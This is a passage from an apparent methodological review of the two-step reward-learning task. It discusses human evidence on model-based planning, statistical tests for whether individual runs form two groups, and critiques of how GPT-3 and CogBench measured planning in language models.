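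### The same story with more people

Psychologists in Madrid repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 students, using the same improved instructions and a preregistered analysis. Their participants were mixed again. The interaction was significantly smaller than in the original 24 people, and the average $w$ was about 0.25 lower (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.41). Excluding everyone who failed any question about the rules made no meaningful difference, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a questionnaire might miss someone who knows the rules and still treats rare trips as flukes.

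The reward effect didn't differ significantly between the two experiments. The evidence that people planned less in the replication is therefore stronger than the evidence that they relied more on habit. The original experiment had only 24 people, so its very high weights may have been partly due to chance.

A second group of 59 people played with each option in a fixed place on the screen, whereas the usual game swaps positions at random. Their reward effect was larger (p = 0.04, one-sided), but their $w$ was practically the same. If the difference is real, part of what the task measures as model-free learning in people is a link between a picture and a hand movement. A language model that writes the name of a ship has no exact equivalent of this link.

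### Before and after an explanation

The story experiments compare different people, whereas *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) compares the same people before and after an explanation. It used a simpler version of the game, with only four circles on a screen. The player chose the upper or lower circle, which lit up the left or right one, and pressing the lit circle might earn a coin. Each choice lit up its usual circle 80% of the time. Participants played three sessions of 300 trials without being told any of this. The experimenters then explained the structure to some of them, and everyone played a fourth session.

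In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers looked model-free. Reward had a strong effect on staying (1.17), and the interaction was close to zero (0.10). By the third session the interaction had grown, but individual tests found model-based choice in only 10 of the 67. A single explanation of the task had a much larger effect than 900 trials of experience. Among those who hadn't passed the test, 21 of 41 passed after the explanation, compared with 1 of 16 who kept playing without one.

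People learned something about the transitions before they used it to choose. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key faster after common transitions (399 milliseconds on average) than after rare ones (514), but their first choices showed no sign of this knowledge. People can evidently know where an action leads without using that knowledge to plan, and their choices alone would have shown only the lack of planning.

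Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also fitted three planners with incorrect beliefs to the uninstructed sessions, and all three predicted the choices worse than any of the traditional models. The wrong-map argument therefore explains these people's initial behaviour poorly, although there are many more possible wrong maps than three. The simplest way to reconcile the experiments is that people who know nothing about the task's structure start out mostly model-free, and that explaining it moves many of them towards planning without making all of them pure planners.

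Fitting separate weights for the two strategies reveals more of this change than fitting a single $w$. After the explanation, the model-based weight rose by 1.17 and the model-free weight fell by 1.04. The rise was clearly larger than any change in the group that got no explanation, but the fall was not clearly larger.

The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the experiment when testing language models. A model that reads a full account of the ships' routes should be compared with people who read the same account. A higher $w$ in the model than in people who had to discover the routes themselves would be weak evidence about the model.

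### Practice can change the weight without instructions

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, changed people's strategy by changing only what they practised. Their 140 students played a version of Kool and colleagues' redesigned game with two pairs of spaceships. During the first 125 trials, the pair stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group and changed 80% of the time for the other. Frequent changes make planning more useful, because players have to apply what they learn with one pair to the other. Both groups then played 125 test trials in which the pair changed half the time.

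In the test, the group that had practised with more changes had an average $w$ of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the other group. A single measure of how model-based someone is would therefore depend on their recent experience as well as on the person. The group with more changes also had a weaker tendency to choose the same ship again regardless of reward.

In this game, the direct sign of model-free choice is that the effect of the last outcome depends on whether the pair has changed. Held and colleagues predicted that the groups would differ in the strength of this dependence, but a regression on the same choices found no difference. The difference in $w$ was fairly small (0.4 standard deviations), and the evidence for it relies on the fitted model.

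### How individual weights are spread

The distribution of individual weights is needed to tell whether people form two groups, because averages can't show this, but published papers often give only the quartiles. The table below lists six groups of participants. The first two played the original game in studies by Daw and colleagues and by Kool and colleagues, the next two were given Feher da Silva and Hare's stories, and the last two come from the test phase of Held and colleagues' study.

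| Group | People | Lower quartile of w | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 2011 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Original game, 2016 | 206 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Magic-carpet story | 24 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 21 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Redesigned game, pairs mostly repeated | 69 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Redesigned game, pairs mostly changed | 71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

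None of these rows is evidence of two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. In the 2011 group and the two story groups, the middle half of the weights lies away from both ends. In the 2016 group, at least a quarter of the 206 people have a weight of 0, and the rest are spread widely above it. In the last group, at least a quarter have a weight of 1 or very close to it. Quartiles can't rule out a second peak, especially a small one, but they show that the shape of the distribution differs a lot between experiments.

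The fitting method partly explains that. The first four rows come from maximum likelihood, which picks the weight that makes a person's choices most probable. If someone's choices happen to look even less model-based than a purely model-free learner's, a fit that restricts $w$ to the range from 0 to 1 will return exactly 0. Suppose everyone had a true $w$ of 0.3, and the unrestricted estimates were normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. The restricted fit would put about 23% of people at exactly 0 and another 4% at exactly 1, although they all had the same $w$. A group of purely model-free learners would also produce many estimates at 0, and the quartiles alone don't distinguish the two cases.

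Daw and colleagues avoided this by letting the fitted weight go below 0 or above 1, so their narrow middle range isn't a product of the limits, but they tested only 17 people. Held and colleagues used maximum a posteriori fitting, which combines each person's choices with a prior expectation of plausible values. This usually pulls poorly determined estimates away from the extremes, but it didn't prevent the pile-up at 1.

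Counting planners doesn't reveal two groups either. The test that found 10 model-based players among Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' 67 gives a yes or a no for each person, so it would divide people in two even if they varied smoothly. At its 5% threshold, about three people would pass by chance if nobody planned. The result that most suggests two groups is that 21 of 41 people passed after the explanation, since some may have taken up the explanation and others not. It could equally reflect a single broad group with the threshold near the middle.

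### Influences that a single scale leaves out

All these weights come from models that researchers wrote by hand, and two recent studies suggest that those models leave out much of what people do. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model propose new models as short computer programs. Their system fitted each program to the first half of a person's trials and scored it on the second half. It then returned the best programs to the language model as examples to improve on. The data came from 548 people who each played 200 trials of the two-step task.

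The score was the Bayesian information criterion, which measures prediction error and adds a penalty for every extra parameter, so lower is better. A simple model-free model scored 257.9, and blending in planning with a mixing weight improved this only to 255.2. Searches reached an average of 221.2 when they started from the model-free model and 221.3 when they started from the blend. The best program from the model-free start had no map of the task. It was the starting model with a rule that shrinks all values a little after each trial, and this forgetting improved the predictions far more than planning did.

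That comparison isn't fair, because the score also covers the second choice, which both strategies make in the same way. The starting models were also very simple, without even a tendency to repeat the last choice. Still, the result means that a good overall fit is weak evidence for or against planning, because a model with a $w$ and one without it can score equally well.

The best program from the blended start kept its $w$ and added forgetting and a bias against repeating the first choice after an unrewarded trial. This bias acts directly on the choice, without changing any value. Someone who tends to switch after getting no reward will stay more often after rewards than after non-rewards, whatever the transition, which is the usual signature of model-free learning. If the model omits the bias, this switching may therefore look like model-free learning and lower the fitted $w$. The exact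 value of $w$ depends on what else is in the model, but $w$ is still related to differences between people. In representative searches by Kwon and colleagues, it was lower in older people (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in people with higher IQ scores (0.12 to 0.19).

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question a more basic assumption, that people learn through a running value that moves a little towards each new reward. Their 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payouts drifted. The task had no second stage, so there was nothing to plan. The best model built on running values predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which can carry many kinds of information forward from earlier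 trials, predicted 68.3%.

To find out where the difference came from, Eckstein and colleagues kept the simpler model's structure but replaced its equations with small neural networks, which could learn any update rule. This hybrid predicted 60.8%, practically no improvement. A better update rule therefore wouldn't have helped, because the model was limited by reducing an option's past to one running number. The models that predicted people well needed richer, more flexible memories.

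That experiment did not test planning directly, but the usual equations for both strategies in the two-step task use such running values. If people also remember particular past trials, a fit that allows only running values can account for the effects of those memories only through its existing parameters, including $w$.

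## How to tell two groups of runs from one broad spread

A hundred runs of the two-step task might come from fifty planners and fifty players who repeat whatever was rewarded, or from a hundred players who all do some of both. Averages over runs can look the same in either case. The difference shows only in how the scores of individual runs are distributed. But short or noisy runs can blur two groups into one, or produce two peaks when every run follows the same strategy.

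### The same average from different runs

Suppose model-free runs and model-based runs have the stay probabilities in the first two columns below. The third column gives the average over equal numbers of each kind of run. The last column is for a single graded strategy that weights the two equally in every run.

| Last trial | Model-free runs | Model-based runs | Half of each, averaged | Equal blend in every run |
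|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, common transition | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Treasure, rare transition | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Junk, common transition | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Junk, rare transition | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

The blend takes the midpoint on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. The log-odds of 0.8 and 0.4 are 1.39 and −0.41, and their midpoint is 0.49, a probability of 0.62. The leftover difference of 0.02 can't separate the two cases, because a graded strategy with slightly different settings gives exactly 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. A regression on the pooled trials can't separate them either, and a mean $w$ of 0.5 fits both.

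Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments where people classify a face as male or female by moving a computer mouse to one of two corners. Freeman and Dale (2012) discuss these experiments in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*. The average path looks much the same whether every path bends moderately towards the wrong corner, or most go straight to the correct corner while a few head for the wrong one and turn back.

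Scores for individual runs can distinguish two groups from a single graded strategy when the averages match. After finding treasure on a rare trip, model-free players stay 80% of the time and planners 40%, while players using the graded strategy each stay about 60% of the time.

### How long a run has to be

If half of all trials end in treasure and 30% have a rare transition, a run of 200 trials has about 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30 trials with treasure after a rare transition. For a player whose true stay probability on these trials is 0.6, the measured rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 30}$, or about 0.09. Groups at 0.4 and 0.8 are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so hardly any runs would be assigned to the wrong group.

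A run of 20 trials, the length of the games in *CogBench*, has only about three such trials, so the standard deviation rises to 0.28 and the groups overlap heavily. The score can take only four values, because a player can stay on none, one, two or all three. The table below gives the expected share of runs at each value for three sets of players. In the last set, the players' true stay probabilities vary smoothly around a single peak, with half of them between 0.46 and 0.76 (a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2).

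| Times stayed, out of 3 | Two groups, at 0.4 and 0.8 | Everyone at 0.6 | One broad spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 43.2% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 21.6% | 28.6% |

With a few hundred runs, a researcher could probably rule out a stay probability of 0.6 for everyone. Distinguishing the two groups from the broad spread would take around 20,000 runs, and slightly different spreads would match the groups even more closely. Three trials per run reveal the mean, variance and skew of the players' true probabilities but little else about the shape of their distribution, so making runs longer would help more than adding runs.

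Using all four kinds of trial separates the two groups slightly better. The interaction score subtracts the effect of a common transition on the stay rate after junk from its effect after treasure. The score is 0 for the model-free runs in the first table and 0.8 for the model-based ones. In 20-trial runs, these two values are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.6 for the stay rate after treasure on a rare trip.

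Real players are harder to separate than these idealised groups. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (2019), Shahar, Hauser and colleagues analysed data from 554 people aged 14 to 24. They calculated each person's interaction score separately from the odd and even trials, correlated the two sets of scores, and corrected the result for the halved length. For runs of 201 trials, the corrected correlation was 0.52, below the conventional minimum of 0.7. It was low because there are few rare trials and because a score calculated from differences combines the noise in each of its parts. They estimated that about 350 trials would make the score acceptably reliable. Of the 31 earlier studies they found that used the same task, 25 had 201 trials or fewer.

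### How far apart two groups must be

Even real groups produce two peaks only when they are far enough apart. An equal mixture of two normal curves of the same width has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. The combined curve has a valley at the midpoint between the groups only if both curves bend upwards there, so the midpoint must be more than one standard deviation from each mean.

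Two distinct groups can combine into a distribution that doesn't have two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins note in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* that statistics teachers commonly use the combined heights of men and women as their standard example of two peaks. But Cook (2022), in *How flat is a normal mixture on top?*, uses round figures of 70 inches for men and 64 for women, with a standard deviation of 3 inches for each. The means are exactly two standard deviations apart, and the combined curve has a flat top with no valley.

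The groups in 20-trial runs are closer together than this distance, and those in 200-trial runs are much farther apart than it if every player in a group has the same true stay probability. If the true probabilities within each group also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the groups in 200-trial runs shrinks from nearly five standard deviations to about three. A single peak is therefore weak evidence against two groups unless the runs are long enough for two groups to produce two peaks.

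### Density plots

Most researchers first look at a smoothed density plot, which is made by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each run's score and adding the curves together. The width of these curves, called the bandwidth, strongly affects how many peaks appear. If it is too narrow, every chance cluster of runs gets a peak, and scores based on three trials produce four peaks because only four values are possible. If it is too wide, real groups merge. For two groups centred on 0.4 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.08, the valley between them disappears once the bandwidth reaches about 0.18.

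Plotting the scores at several bandwidths shows how the number of peaks depends on the bandwidth. Silverman's critical bandwidth test, which *Sparse clusterability* describes alongside the dip test, finds the smallest bandwidth that leaves a single peak and uses simulated data to check whether that bandwidth is surprisingly large.

Smoothing also causes a problem because $w$ can't go below 0 or above 1. Half of any curve centred on 0 or 1 falls outside this range, so the plot shows impossible weights and makes a cluster at either end look lower and broader than it is. A histogram with separate bars for exactly 0 and exactly 1 avoids this.

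### The dip test and the bimodality coefficient

Hartigan's dip test needs no bandwidth. It works with the cumulative distribution $F(x)$, the share of runs that score $x$ or less. When scores have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two peaks make it steepen, flatten and then steepen again. The dip measures how badly the best one-peaked curve fits:

$$D(F) = \min_{G}\ \max_{x}\ |F(x) - G(x)|,$$

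where $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. To get a p-value, the test compares this number with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the hardest one-peaked case to distinguish from two peaks.

The bimodality coefficient uses only the shape statistics of the scores:

$$BC = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}.$$

Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a bimodality coefficient of 0.33. A flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8 and a coefficient of 5/9 (about 0.556), which researchers use as the benchmark. A distribution with two equal spikes and nothing between them has a coefficient of 1. The kurtosis needs a correction in small samples. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives the corrected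 formula because several inconsistent versions were in circulation.

Skewness raises the coefficient, so a lopsided distribution with one peak can be mistaken for two groups. An exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls steadily, has a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so its coefficient is (4 + 1)/9, exactly the benchmark. A set of mostly model-free runs, with many weights near 0 and a tail of higher ones, could easily have this shape. Pfister and colleagues constructed a skewed set of 100 values with one peak that had a higher coefficient than a similar set with two peaks. They also point out that the coefficient has no proper significance test, and recommend using it with the dip test.

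The coefficient also misses real groups. For two equal normal curves, it exceeds the benchmark only when the means are at least about 3.7 standard deviations apart, well beyond the separation at which a second peak appears.

### Mixture models and penalised scores

Researchers can test whether a mixture of two normal curves describes the scores better than one curve. The mixture always fits at least as well, because it has five parameters (two means, two widths and the share of runs in one group) while a single curve has two. Researchers therefore penalise the three extra parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, so the second curve has to lower minus twice the log-likelihood by more than 6 points to be preferred. For each parameter, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm of the number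 of scores, which raises the threshold to about 14 points for 100 runs.

The choice of penalty for extra parameters can change which model is selected. When Kool and colleagues compared models of people's choices in the original game, AIC favoured the blend of planning and model-free learning, while BIC favoured model-free learning alone.

Mixture models can detect groups that are too close together to form two peaks. But a better fit from two curves shows only that one normal curve describes the scores poorly, which can happen because of skew, a long tail or a limit at 0. The components also depend on the researcher's choices. Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, divide a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions into reasoning, memorisation and guessing, and acknowledge that this decomposition is "not unique".

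Freeman and Dale compared the three numerical methods on 17,600 simulated data sets of 250 to 2,000 scores. Some data sets contained one group, and the rest also had a second group of varying size, one to eight standard deviations from the first. To make four-fifths of the data sets non-normal, Freeman and Dale raised the scores to a power between two and five. The paper gives two slightly different figures for some rates, and the table includes both.

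| Method | Called one group bimodal | Called two groups bimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0% | 58% or 65% |
| Bimodality coefficient | 14% or 21% | 64% or 65% |
| Two curves preferred by AIC | 81% | 94% or 95% |

The reshaped data sets probably explain most of the mixture model's false alarms. Some of the dip test's misses were data sets with only one peak. Freeman and Dale counted every data set with a second group as bimodal, even when the groups were only one standard deviation apart, which is too close for two peaks unless the reshaping created them.

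With 2,000 scores and no skew, the dip test detected two equal groups when they were about three standard deviations apart. The required distance rose to four standard deviations when the smaller group had 25% of the scores, and to about seven when it had 5%. More data reduce this distance. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, simulations with 31,000 scores in two equal groups typically reached significance at about 2.4 standard deviations, close to the theoretical limit of two.

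Freeman and Dale also tried the methods on computer-mouse paths from real experiments. In one set of 940 trials, people moved to the correct answer. In another set of 813, the two answers swapped places mid-movement on half of the trials, which should create two groups of paths. The dip test and the coefficient classified both sets correctly, while the mixture model indicated two groups in both.

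For runs of the two-step task, the dip test is the best default because it rarely gives a false positive when scores are skewed but have only one peak. However, it tests only whether the scores have more than one peak, not whether the scoring method created those peaks.

### Peaks that come from the fit

Restricting fitted weights to between 0 and 1 may partly explain the pile-up at 0 in human data. When runs are very short, this restriction can produce pile-ups at both 0 and 1, even if every run uses the same graded strategy. Suppose every run has a true $w$ of 0.5 and the unrestricted estimates vary normally around it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the restricted fit puts fewer than 1% of runs at each end. That share rises to 16% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and to 31% with a standard deviation of 1. In the last case, more than 60% of the runs look like pure planning or pure model-free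 learning.

Noisy choices have the same effect as short runs. When the slope $\beta$ is close to 0, every value of $w$ predicts nearly the same choices. The program still returns an estimate of $w$, but the data hardly constrain it.

Fitting can produce a peak at each end of a plot of $w$ even when the runs don't form two groups. This is clearest when the player chooses ships at random, so that the true model-based and model-free weights are both 0. If the estimation errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a fit that doesn't allow negative weights sets each weight to 0 in half of the runs. Only the model-based weight is 0 in a quarter of the runs, which makes $w$ exactly 0, and only the model-free weight is 0 in another quarter, which makes $w$ exactly 1. Both weights are 0 in another quarter, so $w$ is undefined. In the remaining quarter, $w$ is between 0 and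 1.

The dip test would correctly detect two peaks in such estimates, but it would be wrong to conclude that there were two kinds of run. Plotting the model-based weight against the model-free weight, with one point per run, shows that the random player's runs all cluster near the origin. Two real groups would form one cluster with a high model-based weight and another with a high model-free weight.

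### What parameter recovery shows

Researchers measure this kind of error with parameter-recovery studies. They simulate players with known settings, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Shahar and colleagues found the following correlations between true and recovered $w$.

| Trials per run | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
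| 200 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With their own fitting method and 200 simulated players, Kool and colleagues got a correlation of 0.68 for the redesigned game. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* classes correlations from 0.6 to 0.75 as good recovery, although Shahar and colleagues called the recovery of $w$ from choices poor. "Poor" is the better description when the aim is to find groups. If true weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a correlation of 0.61 leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.23 (one standard deviation) about a run's true weight, even after the best possible correction, compared with about 0.07 at a correlation of 0.97.

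A person's weight in one session also poorly predicts their weight in another. When Shahar and colleagues retested the same people, on average about a year and a half later, the two estimates of $w$ from choices correlated at only 0.16, or 0.21 when they fitted everyone together. Some of the difference between sessions could be real change, but much of it is probably measurement error, because $w$ is recovered so poorly.

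Estimated weights can correlate strongly with the true weights and still turn an even spread into two peaks. This would happen if the fitting procedure estimated most weights below 0.5 as 0 and most weights above 0.5 as 1. To check for this, a recovery study should include many simulated runs with the same intermediate $w$, such as 0.5, and show the full distribution of their estimates.

Recording a language model's probability of staying after each trial avoids the noise from sampling each choice, which produced the 0.09 and 0.28 in the earlier calculation. Runs still differ because the rewards and transitions are random, so a 20-trial run is still not equivalent to a long one.

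### How fitting runs together hides groups

Researchers often deal with noisy estimates by fitting all runs together in a hierarchical model. It assumes that the runs' weights come from a common distribution, usually a single bell curve, and pulls each run's estimate towards the centre of that distribution. For normally distributed weights and errors, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat{w}_{adj} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat{w} - m),$$

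where $m$ is the mean over runs, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of the run's own estimate $\hat{w}$. The noisier the run, the harder the pull.

Suppose half the runs have a true weight of 0.2 and half 0.8, so that $m$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.3. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 keep 90% of their distance from the mean, so the two groups centre near 0.23 and 0.77. Estimates with a standard error of 0.6 keep only 20%, so their groups centre near 0.44 and 0.56. The scatter within each of these groups is 0.12, so they overlap. If most runs are this noisy, the plot has one central peak and looks like a graded strategy.

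If all runs were equally noisy, this adjustment would move the scores closer together without changing the number of peaks, but smoothing the scores with the same bandwidth as before could still merge the peaks. Plotting the fitted common distribution would not show two groups either, because it is a single bell curve, which has one peak whatever the data.

Hierarchical scores can look better on the usual checks. Shahar and colleagues found that fitting people together raised the odd-even reliability of the interaction score from 0.52 to 0.81, but they warn that the shared assumption may make a score more stable and less valid. Scores that all move towards the same assumed distribution can agree with each other without telling the runs apart correctly. To look for groups, a researcher can fit each run separately and simulate the effects of the extra noise. Or they can fit a hierarchical model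 whose common distribution can have two components, and compare it with the one-component version on held-out runs.

### Changes of strategy within a run

The methods so far give each run one score, which averages over any change in strategy during the run. A player who plans for 100 trials and then relies on model-free learning for another 100 would stay after treasure on a rare trip 40% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. The overall rate would be 60%, the same as under the graded strategy. A researcher who knew when the switch happened could compare the two halves, which would differ by about 2.5 standard deviations with 15 such trials in each, but the time of the switch is usually unknown.

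A hidden Markov model assumes that the player is always in one of a few states, each with its own model-based and model-free weights. It has one set of probabilities for the state a run starts in and another for the state on the next trial, given the current one. The fitting program estimates these probabilities and the weights together from the choices, then calculates how probable each state was on every trial.

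How two-strategy behaviour looks depends on the probability that a player keeps the same strategy from one trial to the next. If it is 1, each run keeps its starting strategy, and the runs form two groups. If it is 0.98, a strategy lasts 50 trials on average, and most 200-trial runs contain both. If it is 0.5, the player is equally likely to use either strategy on every trial, and the choices look like those of a graded player, however long the run.

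In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024) first tried a three-state model on a simulated player. In one state the player mainly planned, in another it mainly repeated earlier choices regardless of reward, and in the third it mainly favoured one side. A model with fixed weights described the player as using a mixture of all three strategies throughout. The three-state model recovered the separate states and roughly when each was active.

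Venditto and colleagues then applied the model to 20 rats that had played a version of the two-step task. They measured fit by the typical probability that the model assigned to the rat's actual choice in sessions it hadn't been fitted to. The median gain over fixed weights was 0.77 percentage points with two states, 1.15 with three and 1.37 with four, while a fifth state brought no significant further gain. The rats tended to explore at the start of a session, then planned more strongly, and later became less engaged. In the three-state model, which the researchers examined in detail, the model-free reward weight stayed close to zero in every state. Finding several states therefore doesn't show that a player switches between planning and model-free learning.

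Periods of random choice can also split runs into two groups. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) models people as switching between learning from reward and choosing at random, and reports that people with major depression spent less time in the learning state than healthy volunteers did. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) uses a similar division and assumes that people keep updating their expectations while they choose at random. If some runs of the two-step task contained long periods of random choice and others contained none, their interaction scores could form two groups even though the players used the same graded strategy the rest of the time.

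These models need a lot of data. Venditto and colleagues tested recovery with 5,000 trials per simulated data set, divided into 20 sessions, and some parameters still came out wrong. For example, when a strategy had little weight, the choices carried little information about its learning rate. A single 200-trial run is far too short, so a researcher would have to fit many runs together, restarting the hidden state at the beginning of each. The researcher would also have to choose the number of states. Venditto and colleagues used three because the fourth differed from rat to rat. Archambeau, Couto and Van Maanen (2022), in *Non-parametric mixture modeling of cognitive psychological data*, propose a method for estimating how many strategies a participant uses.

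### A step-by-step procedure

The most useful comparison for observed runs is with simulated runs that all share one strategy. The steps below produce that comparison and protect against the errors above.

1. **Fix the analysis before looking at the scores.** Choose the game, the prompt, the run length and the main score in advance. Use at least 200 trials per run, and preferably 350 or more if the score is an interaction.

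2. **Score every run separately.** Estimate a model-based and a model-free weight for each run, with a term for simple repetition. Calculate $w$ from them if a single number is necessary, but plot the two weights as well. Count the runs in which neither weight improves the prediction of choices, and don't interpret $w$ for those runs.

3. **Simulate one graded agent.** Fit a single set of parameters to all runs together. Let an agent with these parameters play as many runs as the language model did, with the same number of trials and the same rules for rewards and transitions. Score its runs with exactly the same program, including any limits on $w$. Repeat the whole simulation perhaps 1,000 times.

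4. **Simulate one broad spread.** Give each simulated run its own weights and slope, drawn from distributions with a single peak. Adjust these until the simulated scores have about the same mean and variance as the observed ones. This is a harder test than the single graded agent, because real runs may differ without forming groups.

5. **Simulate two groups.** Use the same number and length of runs, with one group of planners and one of model-free learners. If the chosen test usually misses these groups, finding one peak in the observed runs means very little.

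6. **Compare the observed scores with all three simulations.** Plot them at several bandwidths and calculate the dip. If the observed dip is larger than in at least 95% of the data sets from both one-peaked simulations, the runs probably form two groups. Also compare the shares at exactly 0 and 1. The bimodality coefficient and mixture models can support the result, but neither should carry it alone.

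7. **Check whether runs keep their place.** Score the odd and even trials of each run separately, taking the previous trial's outcome from the full record, as Shahar and colleagues did. A run that belongs to a real group should usually fall in the same group both times, whereas a run that reached 0 or 1 by chance often won't. A broad but stable spread would pass this check too, so it can't replace the comparison with simulations.

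8. **Look for switches within runs.** Fit a hidden Markov model to many runs at once, and compare it on unseen runs with a model that gives each run a fixed strategy. If the states rarely change within a run, the groups describe whole runs. If they change often, the researcher should describe the behaviour as switching, and a run's overall $w$ mainly reflects how long it spent in each state.

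## General-purpose language models in the two-step task

Tests of general-purpose language models in the two-step task fall well short of that procedure. The models were not specially trained on human choices and received only a prompt with the story and the history so far. The two main studies used 20-trial runs and reported averages over runs. In both, the more capable models looked model-based on average, but features of the prompts and the scoring, including the names of the spaceships, could have produced much of that pattern without planning.

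### GPT-3

The earlier study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023), tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. The model played 200 runs of 20 trials each, at a temperature of zero. Each ship had the name of the planet it usually reached, X or Y.

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used "a deliberate model-based approach" because of how rare trips affected its next choice. GPT-3 was less likely to choose the same ship again after a rare trip than after a common one if it had found treasure (t(1982) = −6.16, p < .001), but more likely if it had found junk (t(1814) = 2.33, p = .01).

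Judging by their degrees of freedom, the two tests together cover all 3,800 choices of ship that follow an earlier trial in the 200 runs of 20 trials. One test therefore seems to compare choices after rare and common trips that found treasure, and the other does the same for trips that found junk, with all runs pooled. A purely model-free learner would show no difference in either test, but a learner that only partly plans, like the equal blend in the earlier table of stay probabilities, would show a difference in both. Neither test measures the effect of reward, so the results can't exclude a large model-free component.

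The differences were also small. If 30% of trips were rare, the t-values imply a difference of at most about 15 percentage points after treasure and 6 after junk. A planner that always chose the ship it valued more would probably show much larger differences.

Repetition could explain why the gap after junk was so much smaller. In a separate slot-machine task, GPT-3 favoured whichever option it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to, and Binz and Schulz attributed this partly to its training in predicting the next word. In the spaceship game, the same planet's name appears twice in the text for a common trip, while each planet's name appears once for a rare trip. A tendency to repeat names would make GPT-3 stay more after common trips whatever the outcome, which would widen the gap after treasure and narrow the one after junk. But repetition alone can't make GPT-3 stay more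 after a rare trip with junk than after a common one, so the gap after junk, though smaller, is the better evidence for something like planning.

The journal version added a test with the magic-carpet story, which did not clearly replicate that finding. The effect after a reward remained (p < .001), but the effect after no reward was no longer significant (p = .30). The difference between the two results for unrewarded trials could be due to chance, so the new test failed to confirm the effect but does not show that the change of story removed it.

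### CogBench and the comparison with people

*CogBench* extended the test to 35 models. Coda-Forno and colleagues again used 20-day games, with a default of 100 simulations per model and a temperature of zero. They measured model-basedness as the reward-by-transition interaction from a regression, rescaled so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

On this scale, the proprietary models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that good performance can therefore indicate model-basedness. But planning doesn't increase the reward in this game, so the link probably reflects the difference between models that can follow the game and models that can't. A model that answers almost at random will collect less treasure and also have an interaction near zero.

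The score leaves out the reward effect, so a score above 1 doesn't show that a model relies less on model-free learning than people do. It also compares a model that always takes its most probable option with people whose choices are noisy. The planner in the table of stay probabilities stays 62% of the time after treasure on a common trip or junk on a rare one, and 38% of the time otherwise. Its interaction, the difference between differences in stay probability, is 0.48. If the same planner always took the ship with the higher value, it would always stay in the first two cases and never in the others, and its interaction would be 2, about four times as large. The equal blend's interaction would fall from 0.24 to 0, because its model-free side would determine every choice. A model run at temperature zero can therefore look much more or much less model-based than a person who values the ships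 in the same way.

Larger models had higher scores (coefficient 0.48, p < 0.001), while the amount of training data and training on computer code made no significant difference. The size effect is plausible, but 24 of the 35 models are versions of LLaMA-2, a family of openly available models from Meta, which the regression allowed for by grouping related models. The sizes of the proprietary models are less certain, since Coda-Forno and colleagues used the best information they could find, such as a figure of 1,760 billion parameters for GPT-4. Those models also differ from the small open ones in many ways besides size.

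*CogBench* reports that models trained on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, were 11.7% closer to people on average across the benchmark's ten behavioural measures. They were also better at judging their own confidence in a slot-machine task. The paper is sometimes cited for the idea that such training makes models plan more, but its results on human feedback are not about planning, and none of its five hypotheses linked human feedback to model-basedness.

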